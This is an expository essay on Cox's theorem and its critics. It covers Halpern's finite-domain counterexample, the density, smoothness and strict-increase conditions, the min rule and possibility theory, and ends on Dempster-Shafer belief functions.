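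One domain that satisfies the condition is a box holding one fair die for each number of faces from two upwards, from which somebody draws a die and rolls it. Once we know that the die has N faces, the plausibility of one set of faces given a larger set is a ratio of two counts. Since N can be as large as we like, the ratios for nested sets of faces can come as close as we like to any triple. No set of faces makes up exactly 1/√2 of another, because 1/√2 is irrational, but the fractions 5/7, 12/17, 29/41 and 70/99 get steadily closer to it, and the limiting argument only needs ratios that come arbitrarily close.

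Halpern's passing remark that density makes the values of Bel(V|U) dense for each fixed U is too strong, because the condition allows the four events to change from one triple to the next. In the same box, for example, someone who knows both which die it is and which face came up gives every event the value 0 or 1.

### What two dice leave out

No finite domain can satisfy the density condition. For example, two fair dice have 36 outcomes, so Bel(V|U) is always a fraction with a denominator of at most 36, and its smallest nonzero value is 1/36, or about 0.028. For α = 1/72 and ε = 1/100, the condition requires a conditional event with a plausibility between roughly 0.004 and 0.024, but no such event exists.

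There are also gaps away from 0. For example, the next value below 1/2 is 17/35. Two dice yield 397 different plausibilities. A third die adds many more and shrinks the gap just above 0 to 1/216, but any finite number of dice leaves gaps because a finite set of numbers cannot be dense in an interval.

The condition is also stricter than one on single values, because it applies to triples. With two dice, an event covering nine of the 36 outcomes has plausibility 1/4. But if 1/4 occurred three times in a row in a chain, the last event would have 1/64 of the plausibility of the first, and no possible event on two dice has a plausibility below 1/36. The triple (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) therefore does not occur, even approximately.

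This is why Halpern called any version of the theorem that assumes density "simply not applicable" to the finite domains of artificial intelligence.

### Snow's correction

One can also assume that the equation holds at every triple, as Cox did in 1946. Halpern's conference paper overlooked this assumption. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, answered that the counterexample therefore does not apply to Cox, and that Cox's conclusion follows from premises plainly acceptable to him. Snow granted that anyone who denies a premise may deny the conclusion too. He also noted that Paris's density premise is consistent with Cox's later work.

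The journal version of Halpern's paper nevertheless repeated the charge in 1999. Snow's mailing-list post of 1 March, *Cox's Theorem* (1999), gave the exact place in the 1946 paper as page 6, second column, immediately after the crucial equation (8). He wrote it because a colleague had been criticized for relying on the theorem while its correctness seemed to be in doubt.

In May Halpern replied that he was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right about the 1946 paper. He did not think this affected his results or their interpretation.

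*Cox's Theorem Revisited* goes further and argues that Cox's assumption makes matters worse. Cox's proof that a smooth, associative F is multiplication on a changed scale uses nothing about events or beliefs. So a reader who grants that F is associative for all numbers has granted most of the conclusion before considering what Bel is like.

The complaint is fair. A probabilist can accept the assumption, because multiplication on a changed scale is associative for all numbers. But someone who doubts that beliefs must behave like probabilities has been given no reason why F should satisfy the equation at triples of values that never arise.

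Snow did not accept that there was a gap in Cox's later work either, although Cox's 1978 essay does not contain the assumption. In *counterexample to cox* (1999), posted three days after Halpern's concession, Snow argued that Cox no longer needed it, because by 1978 he treated belief as a variable, as the mathematician George Pólya had done before him, and explicitly stated the range and density of its possible values.

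Snow's second complaint, which he thought more persistent, was that later writers treated the theorem as a rule that everyone must model belief with a single probability distribution, although many rival calculi fit Cox's own notion of reasonable belief. Learning about Cox from some of his disciples, he wrote, was "like studying Aristotle by reading Ayn Rand". Van Horn, who found Jaynes's arguments very convincing, replied on the same list that an argument must be judged on its merits, whatever Cox thought. Halpern agreed that Cox's views were irrelevant, but found Jaynes no more convincing than Cox.

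### The same gap in the negation step

To get from the product rule to the sum rule, Cox relied on the two negation equations:

S(S(y)) = y

y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

Halpern's note gives the second equation without mentioning that S must first be converted to the scale on which F is multiplication. On the odds scale, for example, where S(x) = 1/x, the left side is y²/x and the right side is y/x², so the equation holds only when xy = 1. The equation also requires x ≤ y, since a plausibility of x/y cannot exceed 1.

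The calculation with nested events proves the second equation only when x and y occur under the same condition. For a single die, 1/2 and 2/5 both occur as plausibilities, but 2/5 requires a condition with five faces, while 1/2 requires one with two, four or six. The calculation therefore does not cover the pair x = 2/5, y = 1/2. The equation still holds for this pair, with 1/10 on both sides, but only because the die's plausibilities already follow the rules of probability.

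Cox makes this slip in his book. He derives a form of the second equation from the algebra of propositions and notes that it "holds for arbitrary meanings" of the two propositions involved. He then replaces their plausibilities with the variables y and z and differentiates with respect to each. But even if the propositions can be chosen freely, their plausibilities need not take every value or vary smoothly from one value to the next.

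Density also fixes this step, without assuming that S has derivatives. Since S(S(x)) = x at every plausibility x that occurs, each of these plausibilities is an output of S, so the outputs of S are dense between 0 and 1. S is decreasing, so a jump would skip a whole interval of outputs. S is therefore continuous, and the limiting argument extends S(S(y)) = y to every y.

For the second equation, Van Horn takes any x and y with 0 < x ≤ y < 1 and approximates y and the ratio x/y by values that occur along a chain. The equation holds for those values, so by continuity it also holds for x and y. Six lemmas in Paris's book then together prove that, once the power is fixed so that S(1/2) = 1/2, S must be S(x) = 1 − x.

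A proof without density has to assume both equations for all numbers, as Cox did. Halpern could accept S(S(y)) = y as a natural mathematical requirement, but he found it hard to see the second equation that way. He pointed out that no discussion of Cox's theorem except Paris's had mentioned the second equation. Snow's 1998 paper, for example, did not mention it.

The equation is also missing from Cox's 1978 essay. According to Halpern, Cox required there that S(x) = 1 − x, which avoids the equation but makes the theorem less compelling. This requirement alone constrains very little, because any continuous, decreasing S with S(S(x)) = x becomes 1 − x on some scale. Similarly, any associative F of the right kind becomes multiplication on some scale. A plausibility function amounts to a probability when the same scale turns S into 1 − x and F into multiplication, and the 1946 proof uses the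 second negation equation to show that such a scale exists.

Snow discussed the missing equation in 2001 and again in *Associativity and normative credal probability* (2002). He regarded the question of correctness as settled, and attributed the equation's disappearance to advances in knowledge since 1946 and changes in Cox's research interests. He added that other arguments from associativity avoid such equations and so apply more transparently to finite domains, and that results in print since 1959 are enough to assemble a discrete counterpart of Cox's theorem. Snow's account explains why Cox could later do without the equation, but it gives no new reason to accept the equation in the 1946 proof, which most people who cite the theorem have in mind.

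### Three repairs

Halpern's note contains three correct versions of the theorem, all easy adaptations of Paris's proof. The most direct one keeps Paris's first four conditions but replaces density with the assumptions that F is associative and that S satisfies both negation equations for all numbers. Paris used density only to derive these equations. If condition 4 is also replaced, by requiring F to be twice differentiable, the theorem comes even closer to what Cox proved.

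This version applies to a single die, but its assumptions are hard to justify because they restrict F and S even at values that never arise for the die. The only justification Halpern could see is that the equations provably hold at some of the values that do arise, and he left readers to decide whether that is compelling.

Another repair enlarges the domain. Suppose a finite domain W consists of a doctor's list of diseases and symptoms. We add infinitely many fair coin tosses, independent of one another and of everything on the list, and extend Bel to cover them. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally plausible results, so some set of results comes within 1/1,000 of any plausibility we choose.

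To approximate the triple (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), let U2 be the event that the first ten coins give one of 307 chosen results. Let U3 also require this of the next ten coins, and let U4 also require it of the ten after that. Each link in the chain then has plausibility 307/1,024, or about 0.2998. Thirty coins bring every triple within 1/1,000 of a constrained one, and more coins make the margin arbitrarily small. Paris's theorem applies to the enlarged domain, and if Bel is isomorphic to a probability there, it is also isomorphic to one on W.

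These figures rest on the assumption that 307 out of 1,024 equally plausible results have a plausibility of 307/1,024. Cox's two rules do not guarantee this in advance, and the coins alone do not guarantee that the values are dense. Halpern therefore made density in the enlarged domain an explicit hypothesis.

Leonard Savage, the statistician who derived personal probabilities from preferences, made a similar assumption about extending a domain in 1954, and in Halpern's view Snow's 1998 paper essentially uses one too. The assumption rules out the twelve-point example, because if that example had such an extension, Paris's theorem would make it isomorphic to a probability, which it is not. Halpern objects that we then have to grade events we were never interested in, while keeping all five conditions true. The first part is a weak objection when the reasoner is a person, who can grade a coin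 toss if asked, but a stronger one when the reasoner is a program with a fixed list of events.

The remaining repair leaves each domain as it is but defines Bel on a large family of domains, with the same F and S for all of them. Density then requires only that every triple have a close approximation in at least one domain. The triple (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) does not occur on a six-sided die, but it does occur on an eight-sided one. Every domain can be finite, as long as the family is infinite. The conclusion is also stronger, because a single change of scale turns Bel into a probability on every domain.

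In this setting the twelve-point example conflicts with the usual fractions for a fair nineteen-sided die. Nested sets of 19, 11, 5 and 3 faces have the successive plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. The example depends on these same three numbers, and here they form a constrained triple. The set of 3 faces has plausibility 3/5 given the set of 5, which has plausibility 5/19 given all 19. So the conjunction rule makes F(3/5, 5/19) equal to 3/19, whereas on the twelve points it equals (3 − δ)/19. Using both the example and the usual fractions for the die therefore requires a different rule for "and" in each case.

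Halpern thought that using the same notion of plausibility across all domains was perhaps the most reasonable way to rescue the theorem. If two events in unrelated domains both have plausibility 1/2, we would expect to believe them equally strongly. He also thought Jaynes must have had something like this in mind, since Jaynes's reliance on limits of finite sets makes sense only if the same notion of plausibility applies throughout the sequence.

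### Is density a reasonable thing to ask for?

Halpern nevertheless objected that neither the coins nor the family of domains allows a notion of belief with only finitely many gradations. Snow had quoted him as saying that the theorem also excludes countably many gradations, and Halpern corrected this in a footnote. Density is compatible with a countable scale, such as one that contains only fractions.

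Someone who grades beliefs as impossible, unlikely, even, likely or certain can run into this conflict. Suppose two unrelated events are each unlikely. Because F is strictly increasing, she must find it less plausible that both will happen than that the first will, but more plausible than something impossible. She has no grade between "unlikely" and "impossible". A small domain may contain no two such events, so the problem may never arise there, but it does once she can add unrelated events at will.

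Van Horn observed that Halpern never explains why anyone would want only finitely many gradations of plausibility. One answer is that a computer can represent only finitely many. A program that rounds every plausibility to two decimals and multiplies for "and" gets 0.07 or 0.08 from the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.12, depending on which pair it combines first, so its rule for "and" is not associative. But hardly anyone would call this a rival theory of belief, since the programmer regards the difference as an error and would reduce it by storing more digits.

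Van Horn's version of the theorem replaces density with a requirement he calls universality, which concerns states of information. A state of information includes everything the reasoner takes as known, even inconclusive evidence. Universality requires a dense set of values between the plausibility of an impossibility and that of a certainty. For any three values y1, y2 and y3 in this set, some consistent state of information must assign y1 to a proposition A1, y2 to a proposition A2 given A1, and y3 to a proposition A3 given both A1 and A2.

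Van Horn presents this requirement as a minimum for a general logic of plausible reasoning, which should be able to handle three unrelated propositions, however plausible each of them is. The requirement is slightly weaker than this, since a reasoner may, for example, use only rational numbers but may not exclude a whole interval of values.

Van Horn bases his defence on a comparison with deductive logic. He argues that mathematicians would have made little progress if they had needed new rules of inference for each subject, and that we can reason confidently in unfamiliar territory because the rules stay the same. He concedes in a note that many people consider standard logic inadequate for certain domains and have proposed alternatives, so the comparison is imperfect.

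The physicist Ariel Caticha gives a similar reply in *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009). He finds no flaw in Halpern's mathematics but argues from the purpose of the project, which is to design one scheme for all rational individuals, whatever they know or are reasoning about. One person may assign a proposition the plausibility x, while others with different information assign it x′ or x″. In his view, the values are dense because there are so many possible belief functions, even when there are only a few propositions.

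Both replies depend on an aim that a critic need not share. Halpern asked what follows for somebody who is interested in one finite domain and does not want to extend it or think about others. It does not help such a person that someone reasoning about a different domain would need the missing values.

Snow and Van Horn also reply that the notation Bel(V|U) leaves out what the reasoner knew before she supposed U. Once we include it, the possible plausibilities are all those she might assign under any state of information about her domain. There are finitely many only if she limits herself to finitely many such states as well as finitely many events.

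Snow argued in 1998 that she has no good reason to do so. Some events have an objective probability, which a rational person can adopt as a plausibility, and nobody can tell in advance what that probability will be. Van Horn gives the example of whether a radioactive atom will decay within a given period. If the period is an hour, the plausibility of decay is 1/2 for a half-life of one hour, about 0.29 for two hours and about 0.07 for ten. Until someone measures the half-life, the plausibility could take any value in a continuum, even though the domain contains only one yes-or-no question.

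Van Horn adapted another example from Snow to avoid physical probabilities. We know only that a point lies somewhere on the perimeter of a right triangle of a certain width and height. If we judge by length, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical leg is 1/3 for a triangle of width 3 and height 4, whose hypotenuse is 5, and 1/4 if we exchange width and height. This plausibility changes smoothly with the triangle's shape. Van Horn supposes that it ranges from near impossibility for very flat triangles to near certainty for very tall ones, but by length it stays below 1/2, because the hypotenuse is always longer than the vertical leg. The argument still works, because the plausibility that the point is not on the vertical leg covers the values above 1/2.

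These examples produce a continuum of single values, but the associativity equation needs triples, which three atoms of different isotopes can supply. There are eight outcomes, one for each combination of atoms that decay or survive within the hour. Let U2 be the event that the first atom decays, U3 the event that the first two do, and U4 the event that all three do. The half-lives may have any length, so the three plausibilities along this chain may be any three numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The eight-outcome domain therefore realises all of these triples, provided that F stays the same when the reasoner revises her estimates of the half-lives.

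The case of a single finite domain depends on whether F must stay the same when the evidence changes. Suppose two people are thinking about Halpern's twelve outcomes. The first has evidence that gives outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 the weights 3, 2, 6 and 8. The nested sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} then yield the triple 3/5, 5/11, 11/19, and she needs F(3/5, 5/19) to be 3/19. The second person has the plausibilities of the counterexample and needs the same value to be (3 − δ)/19. To accept both people as reasonable, we would have to let F, the rule for "and", depend on the evidence.

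Halpern's result does not commit him to this, because it concerns a single Bel, for which the proof does have a gap. But few reasoners have only one Bel. For example, a medical program with a fixed list of diseases still receives new figures on how common each disease is, and its designers would expect to enter them without rewriting the rule that combines them.

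## Smoothness and strict increase

Density, or a direct assumption in its place, makes the associativity equation hold for every triple of numbers, but F still need not be multiplication on a changed scale. For example, the min rule, F(x, y) = min(x, y), is associative because both ways of grouping three numbers return the smallest. A proof of Cox's theorem therefore needs a further condition on F, and authors have disagreed about which one to impose.

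### Four conditions on F

- F is continuous if small enough changes in its inputs change the output as little as one likes.
- F is differentiable if it also has no kinks, so that it has a definite slope at every point.
- F is nondecreasing if raising an input never lowers the output.
- F is strictly increasing if raising either input, with the other above the minimum, always raises the output.

The proviso about the minimum is necessary because if one of two events is impossible, their conjunction stays impossible however plausible the other becomes. Halpern noted that several published versions of the theorem omit the proviso and so impose a condition that no F can meet.

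Smoothness and strict increase are separate assumptions, because a smooth function can decrease and a strictly increasing one can have jumps. A differentiable function is continuous, though, and a strictly increasing function is nondecreasing.

### Aczél's proof without derivatives

Requiring the conjunction function F to be differentiable excludes some people whose beliefs are ordinary probabilities on a changed scale. Suppose someone reports probabilities up to 1/2 unchanged and doubles any amount above 1/2, so that she reports certainty as 3/2. If we hold the second input at 1/2, her F is x/2 for x up to 1/2 and x/4 + 1/8 after that. The slope drops from 1/2 to 1/4 at x = 1/2, so F is not differentiable there, and Cox's 1946 proof does not cover her.

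Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem: Unknowns and Plausible Value*, complain that neither Cox nor Jaynes justified differentiability "except by hand waving". Halpern finds differentiability less compelling than continuity but reasonable as a technical restriction.

Mathematicians had studied the associativity equation since Niels Henrik Abel in 1826. Aczél's 1966 book solves it without derivatives, in an eleven-page proof. Van Horn uses this theorem to get his additive scale. It requires F to be associative, continuous and strictly increasing, but only on an interval that includes the value for certainty and excludes the one for impossibility.

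These conditions are also necessary. Multiplication is continuous, and it is strictly increasing away from 0. A continuous one-to-one change of scale preserves both properties, so any F that amounts to multiplication on another scale must have them. Van Horn mentions that Arnborg and Sjödin start from slightly weaker conditions, but those must still imply these two.

The argument labels a value by its number of copies of some plausibility t. Strict increase ensures that two copies differ from one, because F(t, t) < F(t, 1) = t, where 1 stands for certainty. Continuity guarantees a half copy, a value u with F(u, u) = t, because F(u, u) passes through t as u rises from impossibility to certainty. Together, the two conditions ensure that adding copies of t brings the value as close to impossibility as we like.

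Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz had adopted continuity and strict increase by 1986, eight years before Paris's proof. A weaker assumption is enough for the negation function S, and Van Horn assumes only that it never increases. Because S(S(x)) = x, S cannot give two different plausibilities the same output, since applying S again would have to return both. No similar condition prevents F from giving different plausibilities the same output, and the min rule often does so.

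### The min rule and its relatives

The min rule is continuous and nondecreasing but not strictly increasing. It gives 0.3 for the inputs 0.3 and 0.5, and still gives 0.3 if the second input increases to 0.9. Combining any number of copies of t gives t, so the labelling argument fails immediately.

Cox's calculus also fails for min, because it divides the slope of F in its second input by the slope in its first. That ratio is 0 when x is the smaller input, and it requires dividing by 0 when y is smaller. Min is not even once differentiable along the line x = y, because its slope in x drops from 1 to 0 there, although Halpern's note describes it as differentiable but not twice differentiable.

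A change of scale that keeps the order of the values leaves the min rule unchanged, because the smaller of two numbers stays the smaller.

*A Measure-Theoretic Derivation of Zadeh Fuzzy Logic* (2026) contains a short proof that no other rule behaves this way at every value. Suppose F is nondecreasing, never exceeds either input, and satisfies F(x, x) = x for all x. If x is at most y, then

x = F(x, x) ≤ F(x, y) ≤ x,

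so F(x, y) = x. In the fuzzy logic of Lotfi Zadeh the numbers are degrees of truth: "Jim is tall" may be partly true even when we know his height. Van Horn warns against confusing these with degrees of plausibility, such as our confidence that Jim is over six feet tall after seeing him sitting down. The proof works for both.

Dupré and Tipler point out that there are infinitely many other continuous associative rules, citing the theory of topological semigroups, which classifies them. One example is F(x, y) = 2xy if both inputs are at most 1/2, and the smaller input otherwise. Under this rule, F(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2. Strict increase forbids F(e, e) = e for any value e between impossibility and certainty, because F(e, 1) is also e, so raising the second input from e to 1 would leave the output unchanged.

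Another rule, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is F(x, y) = x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Under this rule, two steps of plausibility 1/2 give a conjunction of plausibility 0, which means it is impossible. No value e strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies F(e, e) = e, but F is 0 whenever x + y ≤ 1, so it is not strictly increasing.

Every function in the table is continuous and nondecreasing.

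| F | Associative for all numbers | Differentiable | Strictly increasing | Multiplication on another scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xy on the scale that counts double above 1/2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller of x and y | Yes | No | No | No |
| x + y − 1, or 0 if negative | Yes | No | No | No |
| Halpern's F for the twelve points | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### The three-valued assignment

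The min rule matters to Cox's theorem only if some plausibility function satisfies it. The simplest such function sets Bel(V|U) to 1 if U implies V, 0 if U excludes V, and 1/2 otherwise. If you know only that a die has been rolled, "6" and "at least 2" both have plausibility 1/2.

The negation rule holds with S(x) = 1 − x, because "not V" is certain when V is excluded, excluded when V is certain, and open when V is open.

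For the conjunction rule, suppose first that U implies V. Then V adds no information to U, so "V and V'" is as plausible as V' given U. This agrees with min, since the plausibility of V given U is 1.

Now suppose V is open given U. "V and V'" cannot be certain, so its plausibility is 0 or 1/2. It is 0 exactly when "V and U" excludes V', in which case the first input is 0, and it is 1/2 otherwise. Min gives the same values, because the second input is 1/2 and the first is 0, 1/2 or 1.

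On the die, let U1 be any roll, U2 "at most 4" and U3 "2 or 4". Then Bel(U3|U2), Bel(U2|U1) and Bel(U3|U1) are all 1/2. If a change of scale g produced a probability, the product rule would require

g(1/2) = g(1/2)².

So g(1/2) would have to be 0 or 1. But g must be one-to-one, and it already assigns 0 to impossibility and 1 to certainty, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises on any domain with at least three outcomes. With only two outcomes, there are no three such nested events, and the assignment is a fair coin.

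Dubois and Prade's finite example, from *The logical view of conditioning* (1990), is of this kind. According to Halpern, it uses F = min and S(x) = 1 − x, and no function G gives the plausibility of "V or V'" from the plausibilities of V and V' when they are mutually exclusive. The three-valued assignment also has these properties. It has no G because "1" and "2" each have plausibility 1/2 and so does "1 or 2", whereas "at most 3" and "at least 4" also have plausibility 1/2 each, but one of them is certain to happen, so "at most 3 or at least 4" has plausibility 1. The assignment is therefore closely related to their example, though not necessarily the same function.

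A year earlier, *Measure-Free Conditioning, Probability and Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Dubois and Prade, 1989) had used a three-valued logic for conditional statements to extend Cox's framework to possibility measures. The three values were values of the conditionals, not degrees of belief.

### Which condition excludes it

Halpern says that Cox's assumptions block the Dubois–Prade example because min is not twice differentiable. But min is only one function that fits. On a finite domain the conjunction rule fixes F at finitely many pairs, and for the three-valued assignment there are six: the first input is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second is 1/2 or 1. The polynomial

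F(x, y) = xy + 4xy(1 − x)(1 − y)

gives the right output at all six. For example, F(1/2, 1/2) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. It has derivatives of every order, so smoothness alone excludes nothing here.

The polynomial is not nondecreasing, since F(1/2, 3/4) = 9/16 but F(1/2, 1) = 1/2. Adding that condition would not exclude the assignment either. Let p(x) be (2x − 1)³ for x above 1/2 and 0 below, and let q(x) be (1 − 2x)³ for x below 1/2 and 0 above. Then

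F(x, y) = ½(1 − q(x))(1 − q(y)) + ½p(x)p(y)

fits all six pairs, never decreases, and has two continuous derivatives.

Strict increase excludes the assignment for every choice of F, because the conjunction rule makes F(1/2, 1/2) and F(1, 1/2) both equal to 1/2. Raising the first input from 1/2 to 1 therefore doesn't change the output.

Cox did not state that condition, though Van Horn found it implicit in his appendix. He did assume that the associativity equation holds for all numbers, and when combined with this assumption a single derivative is enough. Write r(x) for F(x, 1/2). Since F(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2, associativity gives

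r(r(x)) = F(F(x, 1/2), 1/2) = F(x, F(1/2, 1/2)) = r(x).

So r leaves each of its outputs unchanged. Because r(0) = 0 and r is continuous, its outputs fill the interval from 0 to some largest output m, and r(x) = x throughout that interval. Since r(1) = 1/2, m is less than 1. The slope of r is 1 just below m, but r never exceeds m, so it has a kink there.

Halpern's explanation is therefore right about Cox's assumptions taken together, but not about smoothness alone. If we drop the global associativity equation because a finite domain does not justify it, we have to assume strict increase to exclude the three-valued assignment.

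### The case for and against strict increase

In his book Cox compared a run of luck at cards, which becomes less probable the longer it lasts, with a bank statement, whose final balance is harder to trust the more additions lead up to it. Strict increase guarantees that the balance becomes less plausible with each addition, provided each addition is uncertain even when the earlier ones are right. Under the min rule, a balance reached through a thousand additions would be exactly as plausible as the least reliable of them. Cox's examples support strict increase, but his two axioms require only that the plausibility of a conjunction is determined by two other plausibilities.

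Van Horn separates a weak principle from a strong one. The weak one is that if one conjunct becomes more plausible and the other no less so, the conjunction surely must not become less plausible. The strong one is that the conjunction must become more plausible. Many people feel that the strong one is right, but he concedes that others disagree.

Their best reason is that the min rule needs only an ordering. Multiplying plausibilities assumes that the gaps between them are meaningful, so someone who can rank her beliefs but not measure them has no basis for multiplying. If she regards two events as merely open, she can consistently call their conjunction open too. But then she can't distinguish "6" from "at least 2" on a die roll, which makes her plausibilities a poor guide to betting.

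A more discriminating version gives every outcome a different weight between 0 and 1/2. The leader is the heaviest outcome in U, the set of outcomes still possible. An event without the leader gets the largest weight it contains, and an event with the leader gets 1 minus the largest weight in U that it leaves out. If a patient has a cold, flu or measles, with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, then "flu or measles" has plausibility 0.3 and "cold" has 0.7. Given that it isn't a cold, flu has plausibility 0.9. The min rule then gives flu the smaller of 0.9 and 0.3, which matches its original plausibility of 0.3. Both of Cox's rules hold for any number of outcomes. Van Horn states that min remains consistent with his requirements, including the one that takes the place of density, if F only has to be nondecreasing.

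That version borrows from possibility theory, which Zadeh introduced in 1978 and Dubois and Prade developed. Each outcome has a possibility of at most 1, at least one outcome has possibility 1, and an event is as possible as its most possible outcome. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. Snow (2001), in *The Reasonableness of Possibility From the Perspective of Cox*, showed that linear possibility measures, in which all outcomes have different possibilities, satisfy the equations in Cox's theorem.

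Possibility measures can satisfy Cox's equations if F need not be strictly increasing, even though they break the negation rule when it is applied to possibilities directly. Any event that includes the leading outcome has possibility 1, while its negation may have any lower value, so an event's possibility does not determine its negation's. But Van Horn notes that Cox applied the negation function to converted plausibilities. Suppose the conversion f sends possibility 1 to 1 and everything lower to 0. Then f turns min into multiplication, and because exactly one of V and "not V" includes the leading outcome, their converted values add to 1. The equations hold, but only because f discards everything except which outcome leads.

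In a mailing-list message, Snow (2002) connected linear possibility with probabilities such as 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31, where each outcome is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. When two events differ in their most probable outcome, possibility and probability rank them the same way.

Snow also gave a reason for using the maximum for "or". Suppose we rank hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence. If x implies y, the probability of the evidence given y is a weighted average of its probabilities given x and given "y but not x". So y can rank above x only if "y but not x" does too. Snow says the maximum rule is the only one that meets this condition and never ranks a hypothesis above one it implies. Ordinary probabilities break the condition, since adding an unlikely case to a likely one gives a hypothesis more probable than the likely one alone.

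Snow concluded that Cox's theorem is an excellent justification of subjective probability but gives orthodox Bayesian methods "no monopoly of 'reasonableness'". He was more cautious in *The reasonableness of necessity* (2003), where he found that necessity also meets Cox's standards but sometimes reorders beliefs when they change, in ways that make agreement with probabilists harder.

Recent frameworks often assume only that combination respects order. *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (2026) defines an "epistemic calculus" as an ordered set of values with an associative, symmetric way of combining them and a neutral value. Taking the minimum meets this definition, with 1 as the neutral value, and the paper uses it for possibility theory.

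Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, returns to Cox's own format. In an appendix, Jah requires F to be continuous and nondecreasing, with F(0, b) = 0 and F(1, b) = b. Jah also requires a negation function that is its own inverse and a plausibility that never falls when an event grows. Jah says that F = min then yields possibility theory, in which "A or B" has the larger of the two plausibilities, while multiplication yields probability if additivity is also imposed.

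The axioms allow min in the conjunction rule, but Jah's rule for "or" does not follow from them. He rewrites "A or B" as the negation of "not A and not B" and then applies min to the separate plausibilities of "not A" and "not B", but the conjunction rule requires the plausibility of "not A" given "not B". If A has plausibility 1/2, Jah's formula gives "A or not A" a plausibility of 1/2, but his axioms make it 1. The three-valued assignment satisfies all of his axioms and violates his rule for "or".

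Cox's theorem therefore excludes the min rule mainly by assuming strict increase. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that possibility theorists are unreasonable has to defend that assumption separately, and the bank statement is a better defence of it than the theorem.

### Continuity and infinitesimals

Van Horn defends continuity by saying that many people would find it unnatural for the plausibility of a conjunction to jump when one conjunct becomes infinitesimally more plausible. Dupré and Tipler call the assumption unjustifiable. Propositions consist of finitely many symbols, so there are only countably many of them, and Dupré and Tipler consider it a mistake to treat them as a continuum.

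Suppose someone thinks that a dart could land on one particular point of a line, but finds this less plausible than any finite run of heads from a fair coin. She gives it an infinitesimal value ε, which is positive but smaller than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and every later power of 1/2. She then calculates with ε, ε/2 and 1 − ε by the usual rules of probability.

These values are not real numbers, but she can still meet Cox's requirement of real numbers. If her plausibilities can be listed in a sequence, she can place them on the real line in the right order, by a theorem of Georg Cantor's. She might put n heads in a row at 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which gives 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. She could put the dart at 3/8, and the dart together with one head at 5/16. Then F(3/4, 3/8) = 5/16, and she can find the rest of F and S in the same way. Both of Cox's rules hold, and F is associative and strictly increasing at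 all the values she uses.

Still, no continuous change of scale turns her values into probabilities. If one head had probability h < 1, then n heads would have probability hⁿ, and the dart's probability would have to be below hⁿ for every n. It would therefore be 0, but 0 is already the probability of an impossible event.

An F that is continuous and strictly increasing on the whole interval does exclude her. Whatever values she chooses, those for longer and longer runs of heads decrease towards some limit L. This limit is above the value for impossibility, because the dart's value is above that of impossibility and below that of every run. In the example, L = 1/2. Adding one more head to a run gives the next run, so F(3/4, 5/8) = 9/16, and likewise for longer runs. By continuity, F(3/4, L) = L. The same argument gives F(1, L) = L, so F is not strictly increasing in its first argument when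 the second is L.

Density alone would not exclude her, because with enough unrelated events she could choose a placement that satisfies it. She can also reply that L need not be the plausibility of anything. In the example no event has the value 1/2, so the condition she breaks concerns a number that is not the plausibility of any event. Dupré and Tipler's complaint has force here, because the argument against her needs F to behave well at a value that no proposition has.

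## Whether one number is enough, and what "not" and "and" may depend on

The reasoner with the dart could rank all her beliefs. Cox's first assumption, that plausibilities are real numbers, requires every reasoner to do this. Two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so any two propositions must be equally plausible or one must be more plausible than the other. Van Horn calls this universal comparability. He regards the use of a single number as arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesians and their rivals.

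### Beliefs that resist ranking

A forecaster has two models of tomorrow's weather and no idea which is better. One gives rain a probability of 0.3, snow 0.5 and dry weather 0.2. The other gives rain 0.6, snow 0.3 and dry weather 0.1. Dry weather is the least likely in both models, so she can rank it last. The models disagree about whether rain or snow is more likely, and she may prefer to leave those two unranked. Giving them the same number would not leave them unranked, because the slightest new sign of rain would then put rain ahead, but she would still not know which to put first.

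Cox himself doubted that any number connects Caesar's invasion of Britain with tomorrow's temperature. The philosopher John Norton raised a broader objection in 2007. As Caticha reports it, Norton finds it far from obvious that beliefs come in numerical degrees, that we can always compare them, or that someone who believes a more than b and b more than c must believe a more than c (transitivity).

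Caticha replies that we can compare statements in too many ways, not too few. We can ask how plausible a statement is, how much we want it to be true, how relevant it is or how many bits it takes to write down. No single number captures all of this, but Caticha claims only that one number can measure the "sheer intensity of rational belief". He calls this a tautology, because an intensity can only be greater or smaller.

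This reply assumes what Norton questions. If belief has an intensity in Caticha's sense, one number measures it, but the forecaster's hesitation is a reason to doubt that her belief has one. Caticha also takes transitivity to be a defining feature of belief and says that real numbers can represent a transitive ranking. But the forecaster's ranking is already transitive among the comparisons she has made, and real numbers would add one between rain and snow that she has not made. Jaynes, according to Van Horn, defended comparability on pragmatic grounds, which at least does not assume the point in dispute.

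### Belief held in reserve

The negation rule also requires that if two events have the same plausibility, their negations do too. Someone who finds life around a distant star as plausible as heads on a fair coin must find its absence as plausible as tails. She cannot use these plausibilities to express that she has good grounds for her view of the coin and hardly any for her view of the star. On the probability scale, any belief she doesn't give to an event goes to its negation.

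Van Horn notes that the negation rule and the use of a single number depend on each other. If the plausibilities of V and "not V" could vary independently, we would need two numbers to describe someone's uncertainty about V.

The statistician Glenn Shafer built on Arthur Dempster's work from the 1960s to develop Dempster-Shafer theory, which uses two numbers. In this theory, a person has a total belief of 1 and commits parts of it to sets of possibilities. Her belief in an event is the sum of the parts committed to subsets of the event. She need not divide the part committed to a set among its members, and she may leave some of her belief uncommitted. This measure of belief is called a belief function.

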